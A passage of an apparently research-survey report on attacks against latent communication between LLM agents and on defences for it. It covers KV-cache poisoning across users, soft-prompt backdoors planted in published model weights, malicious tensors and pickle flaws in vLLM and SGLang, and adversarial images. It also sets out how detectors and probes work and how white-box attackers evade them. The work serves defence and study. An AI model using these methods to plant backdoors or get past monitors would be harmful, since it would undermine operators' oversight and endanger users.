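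This suggests that training taught Meta-SecAlign-8B mainly to encode instructions differently when they appear in the data role. By the time it writes its answer, the keys and values for the planted instruction already mark it as a command to obey or as data to process. If another model computed those keys and values, the defended model can do little to resist the instruction. On TaskTracker, attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time in the control, against 24.8% for the undefended model and 2.1% for the defended one. The answering side therefore supplied about a fifth of the protection there, so its share may depend on the attack.

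The missing test would show whether the cache is enough to protect an undefended model. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested swaps for other kinds of training. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then had the original model answer from the fine-tuned model's cache and vice versa. One task taught the models to refuse harmless requests. The original model largely adopted this habit when it received the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost it when it received the original's. The same happened when the trained habit was always answering in German. New skills, such as extracting records from text into a fixed format, depended mostly on the weights of the model that wrote the answer.

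That split would explain why a handoff can remove refusals and injection defences while leaving test scores fairly high. But Loos and Eberle trained only a small set of added weights, with a low learning rate, and the models relied less on the cache after stronger training. A more heavily trained defence might therefore leave more protection in the answering model.

Loos and Eberle's results also bear on whether the problem will outlast today's mappers. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, every major family except Meta's moved its newest model away from a plain KV cache within a year. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the three models Loos and Eberle tested, is of the newer type and keeps most of its memory of the prompt in a fixed-size state, yet it behaved much like the other two.

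### Other explanations for the failure

Confusion caused by damage to the model explains little of why it followed injections. In the control, Meta-SecAlign-8B scored 65.0% on MMLU and 85.2% on GSM8K, compared with 63.8% and 87.2% natively, but it still followed nearly a third of the AlpacaFarm injections. In the jailbreak tests too, mappers that reduced the target's accuracy more did not cause more harmful answers and, if anything, caused fewer.

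The receiving model may also inherit a weakness from the source, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Llama-3.2-3B followed 42.7% of the AlpacaFarm injections when it answered by itself, close to the worst result after a handoff. The source's small size can't be the whole cause, because the reader in the control had 8 billion parameters. But the control doesn't rule out the reader's lack of a defence, and Baser and colleagues conclude that a pipeline is only as robust as the agent that reads the content. The natural remedy is to harden the reader against injections. The swaps by Loos and Eberle give some reason to hope that its defence would carry over with its cache, at least between versions of one model. A mapper might lose that defence, as the mappers often lost refusals.

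The mappers were also at a disadvantage because Baser and colleagues had fitted them to the caches of the undefended Llama-3.1-8B and used them unchanged for Meta-SecAlign-8B. A mapper fitted to the defended model's caches, with examples of the data role, might preserve more of the defence. Baser and colleagues doubt that refitting alone would be enough, because the control failed without any translation error.

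The control doesn't fully support this conclusion. It shows that a perfect copy of the undefended model's cache fails, but a refitted mapper would be fitted to the cache that Meta-SecAlign-8B would have computed. The information it needs is probably available, since Baser and colleagues recovered between 79% and 94% of the prompt's tokens from the translated Llama caches. The jailbreak results are better evidence for their doubt, because those mappers were fitted to the caches of safety-trained targets and refusals still dropped in about half of the settings. A refitted mapper might need many examples of injections in its sample, not just ordinary text in the right role.

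Two other designs, neither covered by CHASM, might keep more of the defence. All four mappers replace the target's cache completely, while *Cache-to-Cache* merges the translated cache with one that the target computes itself. A defended target would still read the untrusted text under this design, but the company would not save the time it had hoped to. *ICaRus* lets several models share one cache by dividing each model into a part that produces the cache and a part that generates text from it, and fine-tuning only the second part. An injection defence trained the same way would have to work on a cache that the training had not changed, which is what a coordinator needs. It is an open question whether a model can learn to tell data from commands under that restriction.

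### Sharing caches between versions of one model

Engineers already have reasons to build systems like the control. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) shares caches between fine-tuned versions of the same model, so that several specialized agents don't each have to read the same context. If one version has a defence that another lacks, such a system could recreate the conditions of the control.

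A model's refusals can change when another model has read the input, even without an attacker. Baser and colleagues cite *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which measured safety changes when variants of one base model directly reuse each other's caches. Loos and Eberle cite the same study as evidence that answering from a base model's cache can remove intended safety behaviour. Lin and colleagues built VReparo to correct these changes, but they did not test attackers or models of different sizes.

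Storing a model's cache at lower numerical precision, a common way to save memory, can make the model refuse less often even if the cache never leaves that model. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. As with mappers, a team that checked only the usual quality measures would have seen almost nothing wrong.

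Different versions of a model can also share caches by accident. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) tested software that stores caches for later reuse and found that its labels can omit which model version computed a cache. In one test, an operator replaced a model with a different version under the same name, and the new version reused the old version's cache for 960 of about 995 prompt tokens. If a company upgraded its coordinator to a hardened model in this way, the new model might still rely on the old model's reading of any text already in the store.

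## Can attackers reach these channels in software now in use?

Exchanging latent messages between agents is still a research technique, and researchers have attacked such messages only in experimental systems. But software that companies already run accepts embeddings from outside, moves KV caches between servers, and reuses one request's cache for another. An attacker may be able to reach a model's vectors through any of these features, even if the company's agents write to each other in text.

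### Who accepts vectors from outside?

vLLM is open-source software that organizations use to run language models on their own servers. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes an option that lets a client send embeddings in place of text. Operators have to turn it on with a flag when they start the server. Clients can then use it through two interfaces, called Completions and Chat Completions.

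The Completions interface adds no role markers to the client's vectors, so the client has to supply the entire prompt, including the system prompt, in embedded form. With Chat Completions, the client can put vectors in any message, before or after ordinary text, and the server adds the role markers around them. This is safer, but a hostile client could probably still include the embedding of a role marker among its vectors. Through either interface, a client could send a soft prompt like the ones Schwinn and colleagues used to stop models from refusing.

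The documentation warns that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server, so it tells operators to enable the flag only for trusted users. It doesn't mention embeddings with the right shape but hostile contents, although an operator who follows the advice avoids those too.

Other companies have built the option into their own products. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged model servers, supports it only when running on vLLM, according to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* guide. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models across many machines, the front end checks the encoding and size of the embeddings and skips tokenization, according to the Dynamo guide of the same name. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends the option when another system, such as an image encoder or a retrieval pipeline, has already produced the embeddings. This is close to a handoff between agents, except that the sender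 is a software component.

Customers of the large hosted services, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, normally send text, images and files rather than vectors. The 2025 versions of the two best-known agent protocols did not define a latent message either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, carried text, images, audio and resources such as files. Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents built by different companies, carried text, files and structured data. Two companies could agree to put a KV cache in a file, but they would have to write the code that loads it into the receiving model. A supplier that can only communicate with the coordinator through these protocols therefore has no direct way to send it vectors.

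### A tensor is also a file

Agents send embeddings and caches as tensors, which are blocks of numbers with a stated shape. The server must parse a tensor before the model can use it, and a bug in the parser can let an attacker harm the server without influencing the model.

vLLM's developers have needed several attempts to fix one such mistake. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, vLLM did not properly check the tensors that clients sent to the Completions interface. A malformed tensor could make the server write outside the correct area of memory, which could crash it and possibly let the attacker run code on it. The first fix, in version 0.11.1, only turned the option off by default. In OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), an advisory in a public database of open-source flaws, vLLM's developers call that fix "not sufficient"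 because servers with the option on could still crash.

Version 0.13.0 added the missing check, and NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) records the gap between the two fixes as a separate flaw. But that check could fail when a server processed several sets of embeddings at once, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a different bug that let anyone with access to the Completions interface crash a server running certain models.

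| Flaw | Affected feature | Affected versions | Possible result | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | vLLM prompt embeddings | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | Crash, possibly code execution | 0.11.1 (option off by default) |
| CVE-2026-56340 | vLLM prompt embeddings, option on | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | Crash, possibly memory corruption | 0.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-55514 | vLLM prompt embeddings, some models | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | Crash | 0.24.0 |
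| CVE-2026-73557 | vLLM prompt embeddings in chat | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | Malformed tensor passes the check | 0.26.0 |
| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM cache transfer with Mooncake | 0.6.5 to before 0.8.5 | Code execution | 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM cache transfer with PyNcclPipe | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | Code execution | 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2026-3060 | SGLang link between encoder and model | 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 | Code execution | 0.5.10 |

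The last three flaws affect connections between servers. A large service may fill the KV cache on one server and generate the answer on another, so it has to send the cache over a network. All three flaws involve unsafe loading of Python objects, typically in the pickle format. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that a pickle file contains both data and instructions for rebuilding an object, and that a program runs those instructions when it loads the file. Anyone who can send such a file can therefore run their own code on the server.

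OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) reports that the connection for Mooncake, a cache-transfer system, listened on all the server's network interfaces. vLLM's developers meant PyNcclPipe to be reachable only from a private network, but OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) reports that a PyTorch component listened on every interface, whatever address the operator had set.

The SGLang case dates from March 2026. SGLang is another open-source program for serving models, and it can run its image encoder on a separate machine from the language model. CERT/CC warned that SGLang loaded pickle files from anyone who could connect to the link between the two. The affected versions in the table come from *CVE-2026-3060* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A few months later, CERT/CC reported the same mistake in another link between SGLang servers, one that does not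 carry caches.

The two vLLM transfer flaws each have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which may overstate the danger to a careful company. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates the PyNcclPipe flaw as moderate because Red Hat's products keep vLLM servers on an isolated network by default, which an attacker would first have to enter. An attacker who can then run code on the server can read and rewrite every cache that passes through it. Both Wang and colleagues and Brito and Baquero assumed this write access in their experiments.

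These are ordinary programming mistakes, and companies can remove the known ones by updating their software. They are not inherent in latent messages, since developers can choose formats that store only data, as CERT/CC recommends. But the history of the vLLM check suggests that more flaws of this kind will turn up.

### When one user's cache answers another user's question

When two requests begin with the same tokens, such as a shared system prompt, a server can save a lot of computation by computing the cache for that part once and storing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, argue that an attacker can't use this sharing to plant anything without privileged access to the server.

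Let $C(x \mid p)$ be the keys and values that a model computes for a passage $x$ when text $p$ comes before it. A server that reuses only matching beginnings returns $C(x \mid p)$ only to a request that also starts with $p$ followed by $x$. The model would have computed the same numbers for that request anyway, but only if the same model version that filled the cache also handles the new request. Serving software does not always ensure this.

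Position-independent reuse is more generous. The server stores the cache of each passage and reuses it wherever the passage appears, whatever came before it. Zhang and colleagues name LMCache as a commercial platform that already does this. The trouble is that in general

$$C(x \mid p) \neq C(x \mid p')$$

and the earlier text $p$ may have come from an attacker. Engineers had treated the difference as a loss of accuracy. They reduce it by recomputing some of the reused positions, typically 10% to 20%.

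In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker sends the server a request that puts a hostile prefix before a widely used passage, such as a company's FAQ. The server stores the passage's cache, which the prefix has influenced. When another user's request includes the same passage, the model answers using that cache, even though the user's request contains no hostile text. The attacker needs an ordinary account and a copy of the model on which to search for the prefix, but doesn't need access to the stored caches or the victim's request. The attack works only if the server reuses passages' caches across users.

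The main tests sampled 200 questions from each of four sets, two general and two medical. For each question, a language model wrote a specific wrong answer that the attacker tried to produce. About 30% of each user's context came from the attacker's stored cache. The researchers tested three models of about 8 billion parameters, both without recomputation and with three methods that recomputed a tenth of the reused positions.

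The headline success rate is 94%, averaged across models, datasets and methods, with any changed answer counted as a success. When the model has to give the attacker's chosen answer, the average is 90%, with a range from 75% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues also report that the attack still works when only 10% of the context comes from the cache, when the server recomputes half of the reused positions, and after 1,000 tokens of unrelated text.

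Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) got much lower rates in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*. They ran the same kind of attack to compare it with their own, and it succeeded between 2% and 68% of the time. They used different tasks and models, limited the search for each prefix, and had an interest in beating the older attack. Even so, 90% is probably closer to what an attacker can achieve under good conditions than to what a company should expect.

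A supplier using prompt injection can hide an instruction on its own web page but can't edit a competitor's. With this attack, if both companies' texts pass through the same server, the supplier could send that server the competitor's public brochure after a hostile prefix and affect what the coordinator later concludes from the brochure. Someone who inspected the brochure would find nothing wrong. The server's operator has a better chance of detecting the attack, because the prefix has to appear as text in the attacker's own request.

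### Poisoned reasoning and swapped histories

Some research systems store caches of the model's earlier reasoning on the server and retrieve the most similar ones to help with a new question. Zhu and colleagues attacked a version that keeps the final part of the reasoning, $R_2$, and discards the earlier part, $R_1$. The stored cache, $C(R_2 \mid R_1)$, still depends on the discarded text.

The attacker uses only the chat interface and doesn't need the model's weights or the ability to see the store. They get the model to write a misleading $R_1$ and then an innocent-looking $R_2$ that contains the wrong answer. In a test of this step alone, a search through chat produced a suitable pair within 20 calls in 91% of 90 trials.

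Zhu and colleagues tested the stored caches on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using science questions from GPQA and two sets of programming tasks. The attack succeeded 40% to 79% of the time when the later question was exactly the one the attacker had prepared for. Encoding the same $R_2$ without $R_1$ always gave a lower success rate, so the discarded text made a difference.

When the system retrieved caches for related but different questions, the success rate fell to between 16% and 46%. The GPQA result is weak evidence, because 20% to 24% is about what a model would get by guessing on questions with four options. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen behaviour by accident. However, the test store appears to have contained only poisoned reasoning. A real store would also contain legitimate entries, so fewer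 questions would retrieve a poisoned one.

A text detector flagged only 1% of the stored responses. It had access to $R_2$ but not to $R_1$, which contained most of the misleading material. Zhu and colleagues suggest scanning everything the model processed while it built the cache. This would require more computation but would keep text filters useful against this kind of attack.

In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) describe a more direct attack, which overwrites blocks of the cache in a running conversation with blocks computed from a conversation about something else. They tested it on Qwen3 models, varying when the swap happened, how much of the cache it replaced and which layers it affected. The swap could steer the conversation toward the attacker's topic. However, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the attacker needs system-level access to change the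 cache. Someone with that much control over a server could often just replace the answer, so the attack is mainly useful to an intruder who wants the log of visible messages to look normal.

### Images and recordings

An outsider who can't send vectors can still send an image. Models that accept images use an encoder to turn each one into a series of vectors, which enter the language model where token embeddings would normally go. Audio works in much the same way. The attacker doesn't choose these vectors directly, but can influence them by using gradients through the encoder to adjust the image's pixels in tiny steps.

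The best-known demonstration with many agents is *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and stored images in memory. An optimized image placed in one agent's memory made that agent behave harmfully and pass the image on, so the number of affected agents grew exponentially. The agents exchanged ordinary images and text, not latent messages. They also all ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model for which the researchers could compute gradients, and a real population of agents would be more varied.

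In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested optimized images on more than 40 open models. The images reliably jailbroke the models they were optimized on, but had little or no effect on others. The supplier in the example could put a doctored product photo on its web page without any access to the company's systems. But for the photo to work, the supplier would probably need to know which model the web-page specialist runs on and have a copy of it.

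Attackers can also put readable instructions in an image, and they don't need gradients to do it. This is another form of prompt injection, and the company can scan for it by extracting the text from the image.

### Soft prompts inside downloaded models

Many companies download a copy of a model that someone other than its developer has compressed or fine-tuned, because it is easier to get or runs on cheaper hardware. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) report in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* that the official chat version of Llama 2 had about 1.4 million downloads in March 2024, while one user's compressed version had about 248,000.

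Whoever publishes such a copy can hide a soft prompt in it. Yang and colleagues optimized one or more vectors, wrote them into the model's embedding table in place of the embeddings of chosen tokens, and changed nothing else. The altered model therefore behaves normally until one of these tokens appears in its input. It then looks up the optimized vector as it would any other embedding.

The attack was tested with several goals on open models from 2023. Ten training examples were enough to make Vicuna-7B print a fixed sentence in response to 999 of 1,000 prompts containing the trigger. In another test, it refused only 4 of 100 harmful requests. Mistral-7B repeated its secret system prompt exactly in 98 of 100 cases. These tests are simple, but they show that altering a single row of the embedding table can greatly change a model's behavior.

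The tokenizer doesn't protect against this attack, because the model itself turns a harmless-looking token into the vector. If the company's web-page specialist ran on such a copy, a supplier who knew the trigger, a rare word, could set off the attack by putting that word on its page. A text filter probably wouldn't block it. The supplier would need to have published the model or know someone who had, so the attack is more plausible for an organized group than for one dishonest company.

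An attacker who can get the company to install a model has other options, including the de-aligned source models and backdoored mappers that Baser and colleagues tested. The soft prompt has the advantage of leaving the model's other abilities untouched, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

### Which routes need the least access?

The table ranks the routes by how much access the attacker needs, starting with the least. The order does not indicate how well each attack works.

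| What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do | What the target has to be running |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere to publish an image or recording | Influence the encoder's vectors | A model the attacker has a copy of |
| A published model that the target downloads | Hide a soft prompt behind a token | The altered copy |
| An ordinary account on the same server | Poison stored caches | Reuse of passages or reasoning across users |
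| An account that can send embeddings | Send soft prompts or malformed tensors | vLLM, or a product built on it, with the option on |
| A connection to the server's internal ports | Run code on the server | A version with an unpatched flaw |
| Control of the server | Rewrite any cache | Any model that uses a KV cache |

A supplier who controls only a web page is limited to the first row, and a hidden sentence would usually be easier to make than a doctored image. The third and fourth rows depend on settings that the operator controls. A company that runs its own servers can keep prompt embeddings off and stop users from sharing passage caches, with some loss of speed. A company that rents its models may not know whether the host reuses passage caches across users.

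## Can the receiver tell a hostile vector from an honest one?

A company that can't close every route to its coordinator could try to detect hostile vectors when they arrive. The coordinator could read the visible statement sent with each cache, measure the cache's numbers, search them for an injected instruction, or check whether the specialists agree.

### Reading the visible statement

Brito and Baquero built a verifier that scores each specialist's visible statement. If the verifier rejects a statement, the coordinator receives neither the statement nor that specialist's cache. They tested it on the 65 questions in which one specialist argues for a wrong answer. Checking statements should help most against this attack, because the specialist can lie in its statement as well as in its cache.

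The verifier rejected 33 of the 65 lying specialists (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest ones (47%), so it did little better than chance. The system answered 13 questions correctly with the verifier and 15 without it, probably because the coordinator lost so much evidence from honest specialists.

When an attacker corrupts only the cache, the statement contains no sign of the attack for the verifier to detect. With the verifier, the system still answered 10 questions correctly under random replacement and 9 under eightfold scaling, compared with none without it. This was probably luck, because the verifier tends to reject about half of all specialists and so sometimes removes the corrupted one. Even without an attack, the verifier reduced the number of correct answers from 22 to 20 and raised the estimated time per question from 2.4 to 4.5 seconds.

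A stronger model might judge the statements better and reject fewer honest specialists. But if an attacker changes the cache and leaves the statement as it was, no model can detect the change by reading the statement.

### Measuring the size of the numbers

Random replacement and eightfold scaling both did damage by making keys too large, and a simple size check catches both. Brito and Baquero's rule compares the size of a specialist's keys with the median for the other specialists, and the coordinator ignores that specialist if the ratio exceeds 1.25. The rule caught the corrupted specialist in all 65 questions under each attack and rejected none of the 253 honest caches in a clean run. It did equally well on the 7,405 HotPotQA questions with two sizes of Qwen3.

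The check takes almost no compute. It also works when the specialists have read different documents, since the size of a key seems to depend much more on the model than on the text. A company whose specialists run on different models would probably need a separate threshold for each model.

These perfect scores are somewhat inflated because Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after seeing the attacks. They also assumed only one specialist was corrupted, so the rule rejects at most one specialist's cache per question. If two specialists are corrupted, that limit leaves many corrupted caches in place, but raising it to two removes about half of the evidence.

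Wang and colleagues tested a detector that doesn't compare agents with each other. It measures the length of the state at each of the model's $L$ layers, which gives a profile $q(z) = (\|z_1\|, \dots, \|z_L\|)$. It then scores how unusual that profile is:

$$s(z) = \left\| \frac{q(z) - m}{\mathrm{MAD}} \right\|$$

Here $m$ is the median profile in clean runs, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from that median at each layer. Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of clean runs exceed it. The table shows the share of attacks that raised an alarm on new maths problems, by attack strength.

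| What the attacker alters | False alarms | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values (PCA) | 4.4% | 84.9% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Keys (PCA) | 5.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Values (PCA) | 4.4% | 26.4% | 42.0% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Hidden state (PCA) | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 48.4% |
| Hidden state (RePS) | 4.4% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5.1% |

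The attacks on keys and values that the detector missed appear to have done little harm. At strengths 1 and 2, where it missed some attacks, accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the clean system and was usually above it. At strength 4, the attacks cut accuracy by 22 to 26 points, and the detector caught them all. The harm from the missed attacks on values is less certain, because Wang and colleagues' tables conflict on it.

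The detector is nearly useless against attacks on hidden states. RePS, which needs gradients, reduced accuracy from 0.870 to between 0.195 and 0.292 by altering one agent's hidden state. The detector flagged these attacks about as often as it flagged clean runs.

Simple geometry may explain some of this. If an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ at right angles to a state $z$, the new length is

$$\|z + \delta\| = \sqrt{\|z\|^2 + \|\delta\|^2}$$

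Adding a vector a tenth as long as the state therefore makes the state only 0.5% longer. The addition can still greatly affect the model's output, because the model responds to the direction of a state as well as its length.

Wang and colleagues also tried a detector that measures how far a state lies along a known attack direction. It caught every RePS attack, including those on hidden states, at all four strengths. But it requires the attacker's own vector or a good estimate of it. A company could attack its own system to collect such vectors, but this would help only if the real attacker used a similar one. In the tests of PCA attacks on keys and values, the detector raised false alarms in 25% of clean runs instead of the intended 5%.

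Even a 5% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. A chain of four agents has three handoffs per question. If each handoff has an independent 4.4% chance of a false alarm, false alarms will interrupt about one honest question in eight.

### Attacks of ordinary size

Wang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. Brito and Baquero tested one who kept the keys at an ordinary size, and their size threshold caught none of the adapted attacks.

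Two of these attacks, random vectors of ordinary size and the specialist's state from a neighbouring question, had no visible effect. The second left the system with 22 correct answers. The white-box attack reduced the number of correct answers from 21 to 5. On 100 HotPotQA questions, it reduced the number from 47 to 16, again with no rejections.

The threshold is still useful because it makes attacks harder. Without it, anyone who can write to a cache can ruin the answer by making the keys too large. In these tests, the only attacker who succeeded despite the threshold could also compute gradients through the coordinator.

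Brito and Baquero then tested whether an attacker could compute a harmful change once and reuse it. Applying changes optimized for one question to a neighbouring one reduced the number of correct answers from 21 to 16, a drop that could be due to chance. Using a single change for all the questions left 23 correct answers. In these tests, the attacker therefore had to run a new optimization for every question. The optimization also used the correct answer, because it was designed to make that answer less likely.

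This is encouraging, but it may not hold for other goals. Schwinn and colleagues' reusable soft prompt overcame refusals on most new requests. They put no limit on the size of the vectors, and getting a model to start agreeing is probably easier than getting it to give a wrong answer to many different questions.

A detector could perhaps learn subtler signs of an attack than size. The best simple statistic caught 35% of the white-box attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. Brito and Baquero also trained a sanitizer, which scores how suspicious each specialist's cache is and can remove the most suspicious one. The sanitizer ranked the hostile specialist as most suspicious on 8 of 12 trial questions, but only once when the attacker optimized against both the sanitizer and the coordinator.

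Across all 65 questions, the sanitizer raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 11 when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, the system answered 6 questions correctly, compared with 7 when Brito and Baquero removed a matching number of specialists at random. That difference is too small to show that the sanitizer was worse than random removal. Its failure to reject any of the 65 hostile specialists is stronger evidence against it.

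### Looking for an injected instruction

A size check probably won't catch the supplier's hidden line either, because an honest specialist that reads the web page produces a normal cache with the instruction encoded in it. To catch the line after the specialist has read it, the company needs a method that examines the meaning of the cache's contents.

The methods below differ in what they assume about the sender and in how much work they add.

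| Method | Model that must have computed the state | Extra work for each check |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for injections | The model used to train the probe | Almost none |
| Probe for task drift | The same model, before and after reading | Two passes over the prompt, one of them short |
| Multiple-choice readout | A model that can continue from the state | Two short passes for each statement |
| Snapping input vectors to tokens | Any, if it uses the receiver's embedding table | A comparison with every token for each vector |

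A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to tell whether an agent has just read a prompt injection. Each probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state just before the agent starts to respond. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the result is high if the latest tool output contains an injection, whether or not the agent goes on to obey it, and low otherwise.

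Dong and colleagues trained probes on eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Their hardest test used tasks, attacks and system prompts that were absent from training. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test to pick the best layer for each model.

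The probes also still detected injections when the attacker adapted the text. In one test, a language model kept rewriting the injection until the agent followed it, and the probes still scored at least 0.992. So a model can follow an injection even when it contains a clear sign of having read one. Qwen3-8B carried out 47.2% of the attacks in a set of difficult cases. Dong and colleagues cut this to 2.9% by using the probe to trigger a short warning in the model's reasoning.

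Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared a model's state before and after it reads a document. They first give the model only the user's task, and then the task together with the document. Each time, they also ask it to list the requests it is about to carry out, and they record the hidden state before it answers. The probe classifies the difference:

$$\Delta = h(\text{task and document}) - h(\text{task})$$

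If the document contains only information, the model's task should stay the same and the difference should be small. An injected instruction adds a second task, a change called task drift.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on harmless instructions, such as trivia questions hidden in encyclopedia text. It then detected jailbreaks and malicious instructions with an AUROC above 0.99 on six models. It also distinguished a question addressed to the model from the same question in ordinary prose. On about 13,000 harder examples, including long documents and other languages, the probe scored 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a commercial text classifier and 0.728 for the open classifier Prompt Guard. Retraining the probe on similar data raised its score to 0.989.

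Both probes suit the supplier's attack, because the web-page specialist is honest and reads the page itself. The company could run a probe inside the specialist just before the handoff, for a second chance to catch the hidden line if a text filter missed it.

Running a probe on the coordinator's side is harder. A KV cache contains keys and values but no hidden states, so the company would have to train a new kind of probe. It could instead apply a probe to the coordinator's own hidden states after the coordinator loads the cache. But Baser and colleagues found that the target's internal sign of a harmful request was much weaker when a de-aligned model had read the request. The sign of an injection might weaken in the same way. The company also can't make the before-and-after comparison if the coordinator never reads the page.

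Probes don't automatically carry over between models. Abdelnabi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe still works after someone fine-tunes the model. Dong and colleagues used a probe on Qwen3-8B to check what other agents had read, and it worked about as well as those agents' own probes, but Qwen3-8B had to read the full text again. A company could therefore use this method to screen web pages with a small, trusted model, but not to inspect a cache that arrives without its text.

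Neither study tested an attacker who writes vectors. A white-box attacker could optimize against both the probe and the coordinator, and Brito and Baquero's sanitizer, a learned detector, failed badly under that kind of attack. Probes are therefore much better suited to text that an honest specialist has read than to a cache from a specialist the company doesn't trust.

### Turning vectors back into words

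People could check a latent message more easily if software translated it into text. Asking the model to describe what it has read is the obvious approach, but it can be unreliable. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked models which tasks they had received, the models often gave generic answers, such as promising to provide accurate information, and sometimes listed instructions nobody had given.

Dong and colleagues got better results with multiple-choice questions. They put a question at the start of the model's reasoning and offered two opposite statements, labeled A and B. They then measured the probability of each letter without letting the model write anything. They repeated this with the statements swapped and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for one letter.

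Of the 128 statements tested this way, the most useful on Qwen3-8B was that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. The model's confidence in this statement detected injections with an AUROC of 0.947, slightly below the probe's score. For the smallest model, the best statement reached only 0.753, compared with 0.979 for its probe. The readout therefore misses some of what a probe can find, and it can only test statements that someone thought of in advance.

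An inspector could apply this readout to a latent message by loading the cache into a copy of the coordinator and asking the copy about an injection. The copy's answer would depend on that cache, which the attacker may have written, so a hostile vector could change the answer too.

For channels that carry input embeddings, the company could replace each vector $e$ with the nearest entry in the receiver's embedding table:

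$$e \mapsto \underset{e_i}{\arg\min}\ \|e - e_i\|$$

This is called snapping. With Qwen3-4B, it takes about 390 million multiplications per vector, roughly a tenth of the work of running the vector through the model. The result is ordinary text, so the company can use its text filters again. But the company also loses much of what it wanted from the channel. For example, a blend of "6" and "9" becomes one digit or the other, and a soft prompt may become gibberish.

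Snapping protects the coordinator only if the coordinator uses the snapped tokens. When Mishra and colleagues replaced steered hidden states with the nearest tokens, the steering effect disappeared. But an inspector who read the tokens and then passed on the original vectors would have seen harmless text and let the attack through.

Hidden states and caches have no lookup table like the one for embeddings. A company would have to reconstruct the text with a method like Luo and colleagues', which takes much more computation and requires the sender's weights.

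### When the senders see the same street

The coordinator could also compare what the specialists send with each other. Researchers have studied this for years in self-driving vehicles, which can share what their neural networks compute so that each sees more of the road.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, attacked this kind of system. Each vehicle $i$ runs its laser scan $x_i$ through the first part of a network and broadcasts the resulting activations, $m_i = F(x_i)$. These form a feature map, a grid in which each cell describes a patch of road. The receiving vehicle combines all the maps to detect the objects around it:

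$$Z = G(m_1, \dots, m_N)$$

A hostile vehicle adds a small change to its own map. Tu and colleagues limited the size of the change so the map would look normal. Random noise of the same size did no harm. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the receiving vehicle detects objects. One vehicle in each group is the attacker.

| Vehicles | No attack | Attack, standard system | Attack, median system |
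|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

The attack weakens as more honest vehicles join, because the standard system averages the maps, so each one counts for less. Taking the median instead of the mean weakens it further, since one extreme value hardly moves a median. With six vehicles and no attack, using the median lowers precision by about two points. More attackers undo much of the benefit. With three cooperating attackers among six vehicles, the standard system's score fell to 35.1.

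Honest specialists don't dilute a hostile cache as reliably, because its keys help determine how much of the coordinator's attention it gets.

Tu and colleagues also tried attacks computed on a different network that had learned the same task. With two vehicles, the score fell only from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks can do the same task with quite different internal representations, which is also why a probe trained on one model may not work on another. The attack became stronger when the attacker eavesdropped on the vehicles' messages and trained a network to produce similar ones, but the score fell only to 72.5.

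Later defences look for agreement explicitly. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, introduced ROBOSAC, which picks a random subset of teammates and compares what the vehicle detects with and without their help. If the two results differ too much, ROBOSAC assumes that the subset contains an attacker and tries another. The chance that a subset of $s$ teammates contains no attacker is

$$\eta = \binom{N-a}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

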